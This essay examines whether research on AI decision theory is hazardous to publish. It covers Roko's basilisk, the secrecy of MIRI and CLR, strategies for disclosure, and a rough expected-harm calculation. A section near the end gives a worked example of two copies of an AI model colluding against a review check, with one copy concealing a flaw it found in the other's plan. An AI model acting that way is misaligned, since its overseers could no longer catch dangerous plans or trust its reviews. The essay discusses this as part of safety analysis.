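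Yudkowsky's hints made a difference. Dai had been interested in both AI safety and decision theory, but hadn't connected them until he saw the hints. He had also mostly given up hope that anyone would care about his ideas on decision theory. No harm came of this, because Yudkowsky wanted people to work out his theory. But when a result is dangerous, telling people it exists can help them find it.

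Danger may have been a lesser concern. In Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Anna Salamon, then a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, but she didn't explain what danger it had looked for or how.

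### The Roko affair

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk. He argued that a powerful and well-meaning AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who had known about the risks from AI but had not done all they could to help, since the prospect of punishment would make such people help more. Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to target those who had considered this argument. He intended the argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's informal proposal for what a good AI should aim at, and concluded that nobody should build an AI of that kind.

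Other users generally rejected the argument, mostly because the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment once it existed. Yudkowsky responded angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. At the time, he said the post could give people horrible nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute was having nightmares about the idea.

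Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument. He had worried that some other version might work, and he saw no benefit to readers in any version, so he thought it wrong to expose them to even a small risk. He was also shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would lead AIs to torture people, had promptly posted it on the public internet.

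Yudkowsky's reasoning supports deleting a post only if deletion reduces the number of people who read the idea. Suppose 500 people will read a post if it stays up. Deleting it usually hides the idea from all of them, but occasionally creates a scandal that brings it to 100,000 people. If the chance of a scandal is more than 0.5%, deletion increases the expected number of readers.

Roko's case became a scandal. A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor described the affair on an outside website, RationalWiki, and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong users believed the argument. Because of the ban, they couldn't discuss their objections on their own site, and RationalWiki remained the main source of information for several years. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he had been promoting Yudkowsky's programme. In 2014, the basilisk appeared in the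 webcomic *xkcd*, and *Slate* ran an article about it titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

The public rarely hears about secrets that people keep successfully, so this case doesn't show that secrecy usually fails. For example, the US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. Early nuclear scientists were also careful about what they published, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead over its rivals. But both groups kept quiet from the start, whereas Yudkowsky tried to withdraw something from a public website after people had read it, and did so in a way that made them curious.

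### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares, then its executive director, gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and its ideas were still too confused to be of much use to others. Its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. A better understanding of AI might also help people build more powerful systems.

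Soares used two comparisons to explain this last concern. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it carries no risk of speeding up AI. Probability theory can't identify pictures of cats on its own, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which of these MIRI's insights would resemble. He thought MIRI should spread insights like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but that it was much less clear whether spreading insights like probability theory would do good.

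None of MIRI's stated reasons for the policy concerned acausal extortion, commitment races or other dangers of decision theory. Soares mentioned FDT as an example of a theory with no practical relevance to machine-learning researchers. He also recommended *Embedded Agency*, in which MIRI researchers openly discuss updateless reasoning. The policy is therefore not evidence that MIRI considered decision theory dangerous.

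Soares also reported that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who knew their ideas might speed up AI tended to shy away from new insights, since they would first have to work out where each one might lead. They said they could think more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything without a lengthy approval process, because they could have an idea first, then discuss it with colleagues and consider its safety before releasing it. The only evidence for this is the researchers' own impressions, but the same approach could help someone who is nervous about studying threats.

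MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. Soares predicted that it would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful feedback from outsiders, and convince donors that its work was worth supporting. Longer delays would also leave others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought MIRI's secrecy would be useful, if only because it would produce data on its consequences. MIRI (2024) later turned from technical research to policy and outreach, but outsiders can't tell whether secrecy helped or hindered that research, because they can't examine what MIRI kept to itself.

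### What CLR keeps private

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes a good deal of research, and its *Transparency* page lists conducting and publishing research among its charitable purposes. The page gives no general rule for deciding what to withhold. CLR's reasons for withholding work vary by project, and it doesn't always state them.

Some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) research is private because it is unfinished. In a review of its work in 2022, CLR reported that its group on AI conflict had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with the intended audience. Much of this was work in progress that the group planned to share later, and it had already sent internal documents to individual researchers outside CLR. Two other researchers had many ideas they hadn't written up, which CLR regretted. The review also mentioned a plan to model how information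 hazards spread.

CLR has been more selective about publishing its work on acausal trade. In 2022, it was developing material on cooperation for a possible manual for people who oversee the training of AI systems. This later became internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). CLR rewrote parts of it for its collaborators and published a post on how AIs might need to become wiser to avoid such mistakes. It also kept private much of its research on when it is safe to intervene in AI development at all. It didn't give danger as the reason for withholding either body of work.

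CLR has a benchmark of how well AI models can do research on safe Pareto improvements, which it plans to use internally for now. DiGiovanni writes that CLR takes seriously the concern that people could use the same work for good or bad purposes. If AI companies trained their models to do well on the benchmark, the models might become better at conceptual reasoning in general. CLR also has tests for mistakes that rule out safe Pareto improvements, but it sees sharing those with the companies' safety teams as a natural way to use them.

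Of these decisions, only the deletion of Roko's post clearly resulted from a fear of acausal threats. Anyone who cites MIRI's or CLR's secrecy as evidence that experts consider decision theory dangerous repeats RationalWiki's mistake of inferring a belief from concealment.

### What secrecy costs

When researchers keep a result private, fewer people can find the mistakes in it. For example, a reader, Lukas Finnveden, noticed that the fallback offer in the 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé was exploitable. A developer who had used the paper's algorithm without knowing about this flaw would have built an AI that was easier to exploit.

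Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether an alleged danger is real. In his 2014 statement about Roko's basilisk, Yudkowsky described two obstacles to such threats but withheld others in case someone got around those two. He thought that experts on dangerous ideas should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular idea doesn't work. Such silence protects people if a flawed threat is easy to repair. But a frightened reader then has to take the remaining reassurance on trust, and a sceptic can't check whether the idea was ever dangerous.

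People who control secrets may have an interest in keeping them. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets brings status and power in a secretive organisation, so insiders tend to see publication as a threat to security. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals remained secretive.

Critics of this argument point out that agencies such as the NSA have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. One critic accepted that secrecy makes an organisation more prone to error and corruption, but saw no sign that these problems inevitably grow with time. If they stay constant, an organisation may reasonably accept them to protect what it keeps secret. Nobody knows how such agencies would have performed with more openness, so their survival is weak evidence for either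 side.

A reputation for forbidden knowledge may also put newcomers off. Bostrom describes how serious academics avoid topics that attract cranks, since they could be taken for cranks themselves. Acausal reasoning could easily have become such a topic after the Roko affair, though nobody has measured how many researchers stayed away. People who leave the field may not be afraid of doing harm, either. Dai, for instance, wrote in 2023 only that he had turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well.

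According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. In the past, other users often explained why there was no need to worry, and the new user replied with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon, who wrote the post, thinks many of these people are stuck in a loop of anxiety, and that no amount of explanation really satisfies them.

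Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about. If the worry persists, Raemon suggests considering a therapist, or checking with a psychiatrist for depression or anxiety. Another suggestion is to ask a friend to take the subject seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. These are guesses, since Raemon hasn't seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried. But Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't distressed by it.

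One moderator's impressions suggest that Bostrom's remedy of providing fuller information won't help everyone, but they aren't enough to establish what share of readers become distressed or whether the ban made matters worse. Bostrom also notes that a vivid description can set off psychological reactions that dry prose would not. A researcher can analyse acausal threats using payoffs and probabilities, without describing any punishments, and can explain early on why such threats probably don't work on humans.

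### Publishing, delaying, sharing or withholding

Open publication is a sensible default because it gives the most people a chance to find errors, build on the result and protect AI systems from any weakness it reveals. The case for it is especially strong if potential adversaries already know the result or could easily get it from an AI model, because publication then mostly helps defenders catch up. The main drawback is that a researcher can't take back a published result.

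Another option is to publish a defence before the threat it protects against, as security researchers often wait for a company to fix its software before they describe a flaw. Suppose developers need six months to install a defence, and someone else will rediscover the threat within 24 months, with each month equally likely. If the researcher publishes only the defence, the developers have a 75% chance of finishing before the threat is rediscovered. If the defence reveals enough about the threat to shorten the 24 months to 12, the chance falls to 50%.

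Delaying publication is pointless if nobody will install the defence. It can also slow defenders down, because security researchers who keep discoveries to themselves while they wait for a fix may fall behind attackers who share tips freely.

A researcher can also tell only a few people. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about dangerous information in biology, point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. How many people to tell depends on how likely each is to help and how likely each is to leak the idea. If each person independently has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 2% chance of leaking the result, telling ten people gives about a 65% chance that at least one notices the flaw and an 18% chance of a leak.

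| People told | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 40 | 99% | 55% |

Going from six people to 20 raises the chance of finding the flaw by 41 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 22. Going from 20 to 40 raises the chance of finding the flaw by only 11 points and the chance of a leak by another 22. Close colleagues tend to miss the same mistakes, so a small group is less likely to find the flaw than the table shows unless it includes people who think differently. Bostrom says that scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own fields, which is a reason to include an outsider. A sceptic who has seen the result can also tell the public whether the danger is real without revealing the details.

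A researcher who withholds a result completely can still share or publish it later. This is the best reason for caution when the harm could be great and the researcher is unsure. But withholding works only if everyone else who has the result also keeps quiet. If five groups independently discover something they ought to withhold, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. Because of this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, a researcher who suspects that others have the same result has a reason to consult them before acting.

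### A result that makes binding easier

Suppose a researcher discovers a reliable way for an AI to lock in a demand and prove to others that it has. In the 60/40 game, if everyone has this technique and judges the other side correctly, the parties fight in 4% of cases. If only one party has it, that party locks in a demand for 60, the other accepts 40, and they never fight. Keeping the technique secret may therefore prevent conflict, but it favours whoever already has it.

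Secrecy is risky because both parties may find the technique without knowing that the other has it. Suppose that each has a 15% chance of finding it and knows this about the other. Committing is worthwhile as long as the other party is less than 20% likely to commit, so whoever finds the technique uses it. The parties fight only when both have found it, which happens in about 2% of cases. In this example, withholding the result is safer than publishing it.

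The comparison changes if rediscovery is likely and the parties don't realise it. Suppose that each party has a 50% chance of finding the technique but thinks the other has only a 10% chance. Whoever finds it still uses it, so they fight whenever both find it. This happens in 25% of cases, about six times as often as if the technique were public. If they had judged each other's chances correctly, they would have committed less often and fought in only 4% of cases.

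The researcher should therefore first withhold the technique from the public and find out how easily others could discover it, for example by giving an AI model the problem without the answer. If others are unlikely to discover it, there is little reason to publish. If they are likely to, the researcher could warn developers that rivals may soon be able to bind themselves, without explaining how. Dai's experience with Yudkowsky's hints suggests that even this warning could help someone find the technique, but that matters less if they would probably find it anyway.

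In the meantime, it makes sense to share the technique with a few people who work on ways to prevent clashes, such as a delay before commitments become binding. Researchers who study safe Pareto improvements may also need it, because AIs have to make credible commitments to use such improvements. A version that supports only cooperative commitments, or lets parties back out for a known penalty, would be a better candidate for publication if the researcher can design one.

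### A result that makes refusing threats easier

Suppose a researcher finds a way to help AIs refuse threats, perhaps by estimating more accurately whether a threatener would lose by following through. In the earlier example of an ordinary threat, the target loses 40 by conceding and 100 by refusing. On average, an AI that concedes 30% of the time loses 82 per threat, and the threatener gains 5.

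With the new method, the AI concedes only 10% of the time. A threatener who knows this expects to lose 5 by making a threat, so leaves the AI alone. But if threateners don't know, they will keep making threats, and the AI will lose an average of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94 each time, which is more than before. A developer who adopted the method in secret could therefore make its AI worse off, at least until threateners learned from experience. Publishing the method helps protect the AI because refusal deters threats only if threateners expect it.

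The researcher may still be wise to withhold some details. A threatener who knew exactly how the AI estimates other people's costs might learn to disguise a threat as an ordinary demand. The researcher could publish the general method and evidence that it works, and let a few independent experts check the exact tests the AI uses. If the researcher found that a particular system still gives in to 35% of threats, they should tell the developer and allow time to fix the problem before publishing the figure.

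Publishing the method does not deter people who make threats regardless of how their targets respond. Against them, an AI that uses the method loses 94 per threat instead of 82, whether or not the method is public. A reviewer who expects many such threats has reason to question whether AIs should use the method at all.

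## Weighing the expected harm against the value of the work

A method for refusing threats helps against some threateners and hurts against others, and the same is true of many results about commitment and bargaining. A reviewer can weigh the two sides in a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers:

- the chance that the result influences an important AI system
- the chance that nobody would have found the result in time otherwise
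- the chance that the system gets into a conflict where the result matters
- how often the result prevents a catastrophe in such a conflict, minus how often it causes one

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of influence is 5%, the chance that nobody else would have found the result in time is 20%, and the chance of a relevant conflict is 10%. In such a conflict, the result prevents a catastrophe 3% of the time and causes one 2% of the time. The estimated reduction in the risk of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.00001, or 10 in a million. This is the difference between a 30-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 20-in-a-million chance of causing one.

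### Which disagreements change the answer

Two common sceptical arguments each lower one of these numbers. The 20% might fall to 2% if AI would almost certainly find the result anyway, and the 10% might fall to 0.1% if the conflicts are exotic. The table gives all the chances per million.

| Assumption | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
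| Original numbers | 30 | 20 | Falls by 10 |
| AI would almost certainly find the result anyway | 3 | 2 | Falls by 1 |
| Relevant conflicts are very rare | 0.3 | 0.2 | Falls by 0.1 |
| The result is twice as likely to influence a system | 60 | 40 | Falls by 20 |
| The result causes a catastrophe 4% of the time | 30 | 40 | Rises by 10 |

The sceptical arguments reduce the expected harm and the expected benefit by the same proportion, so they don't change which is larger. They are good reasons to work on something else, but they aren't evidence that a paper is safe. A paper that hurts more often than it helps still adds risk, though less than it would if the arguments were wrong.

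Whether the work is worth doing also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. A decision theory project that reduced its probability by 10 in a million would save 80,000 lives on average. But if the same researcher could instead reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 100 in a million, the project would be a poor choice even though it does some good.

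The size of the estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. If the estimated chances of influence, of nobody else finding the result, and of conflict are each ten times too high, the true benefit is 1,000 times smaller than estimated. A reviewer who wants to know whether the work is harmful should therefore spend most of their time on how the result would help or hurt in particular conflicts.

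### Early harm and late benefit

The chance that someone else would have made the same discovery may not reduce a paper's expected harm and benefit by the same proportion. Suppose a paper describes a new kind of threat and a principle for defending against it. Someone could use the threat within a year, but developers would need ten years to turn the principle into a working defence. The chance that nobody else would have found the threat in time to use it is 20%. But AI would have ten years to find the defence without the paper, so the chance that the paper makes a difference to the defence is only 5%.

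The chance of causing a catastrophe stays at 20 in a million, while the chance of preventing one falls from 30 to 7.5 in a million, so the paper now increases the risk by 12.5 in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the paper does more harm than good whenever the chance that the defence would be missing without it is below about 13%. In this case, the argument that AI will find everything anyway counts against publishing the paper.

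The timing can also favour the work. If designers learn of a flaw from a proof before they build a system, and an adversary can exploit the flaw only after release, the benefit comes before the harm. Dai has pointed out that AI safety research can have a large effect even if it advances the field by only a few months or years. A few months are enough if they bring the result to a company before it decides how its system will bargain.

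The harm and the benefit can also depend on what different people do. If developers have a 5% chance of using a defence but adversaries have a 10% chance of using the threat it reveals, the original estimate changes to 30 in a million against 40. Dai had a similar concern about publishing UDT. He thought academics would probably either ignore it or adopt it without worrying about AI risk, then try the trick to see whether it made their AI do something interesting.

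The estimate also counts every catastrophe as equally bad. If the catastrophes the result causes are twice as bad as the ones it prevents, a 20-in-a-million chance of causing one outweighs a 30-in-a-million chance of preventing one.

### The 2012 dispute

In 2012, Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, argued about the possible early harm and late benefit of research on friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Dai thought that doing this research publicly could make unfriendly AI more likely, and he gave decision theory as an example. He had become concerned that his own decision theory research might be dangerous, but was "having trouble getting even myself to stop".

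Dai doubted that researchers could keep to safe problems, because it is hard to tell beforehand which problems are safe and hard to slow research down once it has momentum. The problems are also connected. For instance, working out what humanity would want on reflection seems to require an account of preference, which leads to decision theory and then to reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts. People who start with a harmless problem will naturally become interested in the others, and some may publish dangerous results to advance their careers.

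Another participant replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points. This puzzled Dai, because the Singularity Institute was already encouraging public research and had published a list of open problems. Dai thought the benefits of public research were large only if people had a significant chance of building friendly AI before someone built the unfriendly kind. Otherwise, it would mainly leave less time for other plans, such as making humans more intelligent or running copies of human brains on computers.

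Nesov agreed that the chance of success was tiny, but wanted to increase it. He thought research might raise the risk over the next few years but still lower the risk that humanity never succeeds. He recalled estimating the chance of never solving the problem at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't.

On those figures, research raises the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. That would justify a considerable short-term risk, because the figures should already account for disasters along the way. But Nesov's figures were guesses, and the case for research depends on the two-point difference between them. If he overestimated the chance of success with research by three percentage points, his conclusion would be reversed.

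Another commenter objected that nobody can predict long-term effects, so people shouldn't accept a more predictable short-term loss to achieve them. The commenter wanted all research to stop until the researchers had either reached agreement with Dai and others who had reservations or come to a natural stopping point. This advice is reasonable when the short-term loss is predictable, but the claim that research would bring unfriendly AI sooner was itself a forecast.

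Nesov proposed starting the research openly and later continuing it in secret. An open project would develop the theory faster and attract talented people, and a closed one could take over as the work approached an actual AI. He thought it was too early to close the research because there was hardly any theory yet. Dai replied that open research would have momentum, so people would need to stop encouraging it well before the closed project began.

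Dai returned to these arguments in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He wrote that MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI had predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that the plan itself had sped up AI much. He guessed that DeepMind's founders saw MIRI as a safety group with nothing relevant to add to AI capabilities, and he noted that DeepMind took a very different technical direction. Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky's public warnings might have sped up AI by drawing attention to it, but that they had also helped to create the field of alignment. If Byrnes is right, publicity did more than MIRI's technical work to bring powerful AI closer, so this history offers little support for the fear that theorems would speed up AI.

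Byrnes also objected that Dai had listed reasons why MIRI's plan was bad without comparing it with the alternatives. The plan's defenders, as he understood them, had always thought it was very bad but that every other plan was worse. Byrnes was sceptical of Dai's preferred alternative, producing more human geniuses first, because they would probably speed up both dangerous AI and safety research. As in the table, if a change multiplies harm and benefit equally, we can't tell from it which is larger.

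### Whether the dangers are too exotic to matter

The charge that these worries are speculative came up again in February 2026, in a LessWrong discussion that Dai started. One participant was surprised that acausal threats and commitment races had ever been a leading reason to study decision theory, and called them an exotic kind of failure, much less urgent than preventing a takeover by AI agents.

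This is a reasonable argument about priorities, since developers already have to deal with agents that act against instructions, whereas nobody has seen two AI systems ruin each other in a commitment race. But nobody has seen a surrogate goal prevent a war either, so anyone who dismisses the danger because it hasn't been observed should dismiss the promised benefits too.

Some of the relevant situations are more ordinary than contact with distant superintelligences. Another participant said that when safety staff at leading AI companies discuss decision theory, it is usually because copies of a model might collude against the people monitoring them. Researchers at Anthropic described this possibility in 2022. For example, an agent that follows EDT might not point out the flaws in a plan written by another copy of itself.

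Suppose two copies of a model each write a flawed plan and then review the other's. A copy gets 3 points if its own plan passes and 1 point if it reports the flaw in the other plan. Reporting earns a copy 1 extra point whatever the other does, so two CDT copies both report, and each gets 1 point. An EDT copy expects the other copy to choose as it does, so it doesn't report the flaw. Both plans then pass, and each copy gets 3 points.

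The developer would prefer the CDT reviewers. Yet the same reasoning that defeats this safety check also lets two copies of an AI cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where it may prevent a damaging conflict. Someone assessing the research who considers only bargaining between rival AIs could therefore count a result as helpful and miss a more immediate harm. The example suggests that a relevant conflict is more likely than sceptics assume, but it doesn't necessarily favour the research.

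Sceptics also doubt that the theory will influence real systems at all. In an earlier discussion, a machine-learning researcher argued that UDT does little to explain the Go-playing program AlphaGo and would probably do little to explain the first powerful AI systems. The researcher expected those systems to be only somewhat more capable than humans, so people could make them safe by more direct methods and then use them to work out the theory. Someone replied that probability theory, game theory and CDT had all helped people understand how to build programs like AlphaGo's successor. The two largely agreed that the question was whether newer theories could become as successful and influential soon enough.

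### What the research is supposed to achieve

The four-number estimate assumes that a result does good by shaping an AI system. Many people work on decision theory for other reasons. Rob Bensinger valued it for exposing gaps in people's understanding. He has explained that MIRI didn't study it to make AI systems "decision-theoretic", or because it feared that someone would build CDT into an AI by mistake. He also didn't want decision theorists to try to build AI systems.

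This defence suggests that a result is less likely to influence a system directly, but it doesn't show that the result is safe. A developer can use a theorem in ways its author didn't intend, and language models learn from published text whatever its purpose. The defence is most convincing for work that explains why a design fails without supplying a better way to make threats or commitments.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives a more direct reason to expect the benefits to exceed the harms. It claims that designing aligned AI that is smarter than humans requires theory that isn't needed to design misaligned AI. If decision theory is part of that extra theory, careful developers will gain more from it than careless ones. But this is hard to establish for any particular result. A better theory of bargaining would help an agent get what it wants even if it wants something terrible. Dai's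 point about connected problems also suggests that the extra theory may not stay separate from the rest.

In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, a commenter observed that other research could also provide several of the benefits Dai claimed, such as learning about the nature of philosophy. Dai agreed that he hadn't compared decision theory with the alternatives. But he found it easier to make progress on decision theory than on many other philosophical problems, because a decision theory has to solve so many puzzles at once that real progress is easier to recognise. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this view.

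By February 2026, Dai thought the research was useful to AI safety mainly indirectly, by showing that decision theory is hard and that people are unlikely to get it right unless they pause or stop AI development. On this view, a paper that exposes a new problem can be valuable even if nobody solves it. Such a paper also gives an adversary little to use, unless it identifies a weakness in a particular system.

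On this view, a paper that seems to solve decision theory could do harm by giving developers false confidence. Dai has noted that Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, once looked very good but turned out to be incomplete. He thought the same of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. He didn't see how a team with similarly impressive ideas could become confident that those ideas were complete.

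### Problems that decision-makers can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai made a more general argument about false confidence. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so they may release the AI anyway. Solving legible problems brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks that work on legible problems may have low or even negative value, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

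Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it solves a legible problem, which will take six years. Researchers will solve an illegible problem, perhaps about how the AI makes commitments, at a random time in the next ten years, so they have a 60% chance of finishing before the release. If extra work solves the legible problem a year sooner, their chance falls to 50%. If someone instead makes the illegible problem clear to the company, and there is a 30% chance that the company then waits for a solution, the chance that the problem is solved before the release rises to 72%.

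One reader doubted that leaders would delay a release because of obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders ignore even obvious problems, explaining an obscure one won't delay a release, and solving an obvious one won't hasten it. Another reader pointed out that problems become obvious gradually, and that trying to solve one is probably a good way to help others see it.

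The argument also implies that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, because further progress may encourage a release while other problems remain hidden. Dai advises organisations to watch for this and change direction, though habit and momentum will make that difficult. For now, decision theory is probably still obscure to most leaders. Dai wants philosophers to begin by making such problems clearer to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, and doesn't necessarily expect them to find solutions.

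Five days after that post, Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) listed the problems he had tried to explain over the years. Seeing them together made him doubt that anyone could make them all clear to the right people. He suggested it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so acting only on the ones they can see would be very risky. A decision theorist could support this case with a few well-explained puzzles, without publishing every technical result.

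### Acting when even the sign is unknown

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether a result would do more harm than good. Suppose the result would either help 1 percentage point more often than it hurts or hurt 1 point more often than it helps, and both cases are equally likely. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the project would either reduce the risk by 10 in a million or increase it by the same amount, so its expected effect on the risk is zero.

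If a preliminary study could show which case is true, the researcher would go ahead only in the good case, and the expected reduction in risk would be 5 in a million. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still give an expected reduction of 3 in a million. The study might be a few worked examples with different adversaries, or a small experiment on models that nobody has deployed. It must itself be safe, so it shouldn't involve building and releasing the technique.

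If no such study is possible, the researcher has little reason to choose the project over a more clearly beneficial one, such as safer work on commitment. Someone unusually well suited to the uncertain project could start with the parts that would be useful whichever way the question turns out. For example, a researcher who wants to study irrevocable commitments could begin with ways to detect when two commitments conflict.

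It also helps to decide in advance what would justify stopping, because curiosity can lead researchers to continue despite their concerns. After raising his concerns, Dai still agreed to attend a MIRI workshop. When someone asked whether he was worried about adding fuel to the fire, he said he was "really curious" about where the participants would take decision theory. A researcher could agree with a colleague to pause if, for example, the project produced a practical method for locking in demands, and let the colleague judge whether that had happened.

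### What would count as stifling useful work

Worrying about harmful research can also discourage good research. One of Dai's readers argued that the fear of advancing AI capabilities frightens people out of thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways. The reader thought this fear had almost certainly slowed progress on obscure problems more than it had slowed AI. Another reader had the impression that harmful advances had outweighed missed opportunities, but admitted that the question would be difficult to study objectively.

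A restriction can reduce or increase risk, depending on which projects it stops. Suppose that nine of ten proposed projects would each reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million, and the tenth would increase it by 20 in a million. Allowing all ten would increase the risk by 11 in a million, and banning them all would leave it unchanged. A review that stops the dangerous project 80% of the time, and wrongly stops each good one 20% of the time, would on average reduce the risk by 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 in a million. But if the tenth project were as good as the others, the same review would only block useful work.

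A rule that work must stop whenever anyone has reservations would be much more restrictive. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If five reviewers can each veto a project, and each independently objects to 10% of harmless projects, they will block about 41% of harmless projects. It is better to ask an objector to describe who would use the result, what they would do with it, and why the harm would exceed the benefit. The reviewers can then check the argument, and the researcher may be able to change the project to address the objection.

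Demanding proof of safety before any work begins would also stifle research, because people often need the research to find out what is dangerous. In one online discussion, a participant asked whether humanity should vigorously try to make bird flu deadlier just because safety requires more research. Another answered that scientists already know enough about flu to tell which experiments are dangerous, but that the study of advanced AI is nowhere near that stage. This second participant compared the critics to someone in 1892 shouting at the virology pioneer Dmitri Ivanovsky to stop until he knew his research was safe.

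The comparison supports basic research, but it doesn't justify every experiment. Decision theorists already know that making irrevocable commitments easier can lead to more conflict, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for precautions when a project would do this. For example, the reviewer could ask the researcher to show the result to two colleagues before posting it, which would take a few weeks. Discouraging students from learning why XOR blackmail works on EDT agents would protect almost nobody and leave fewer people able to recognise the same flaw in a new system.
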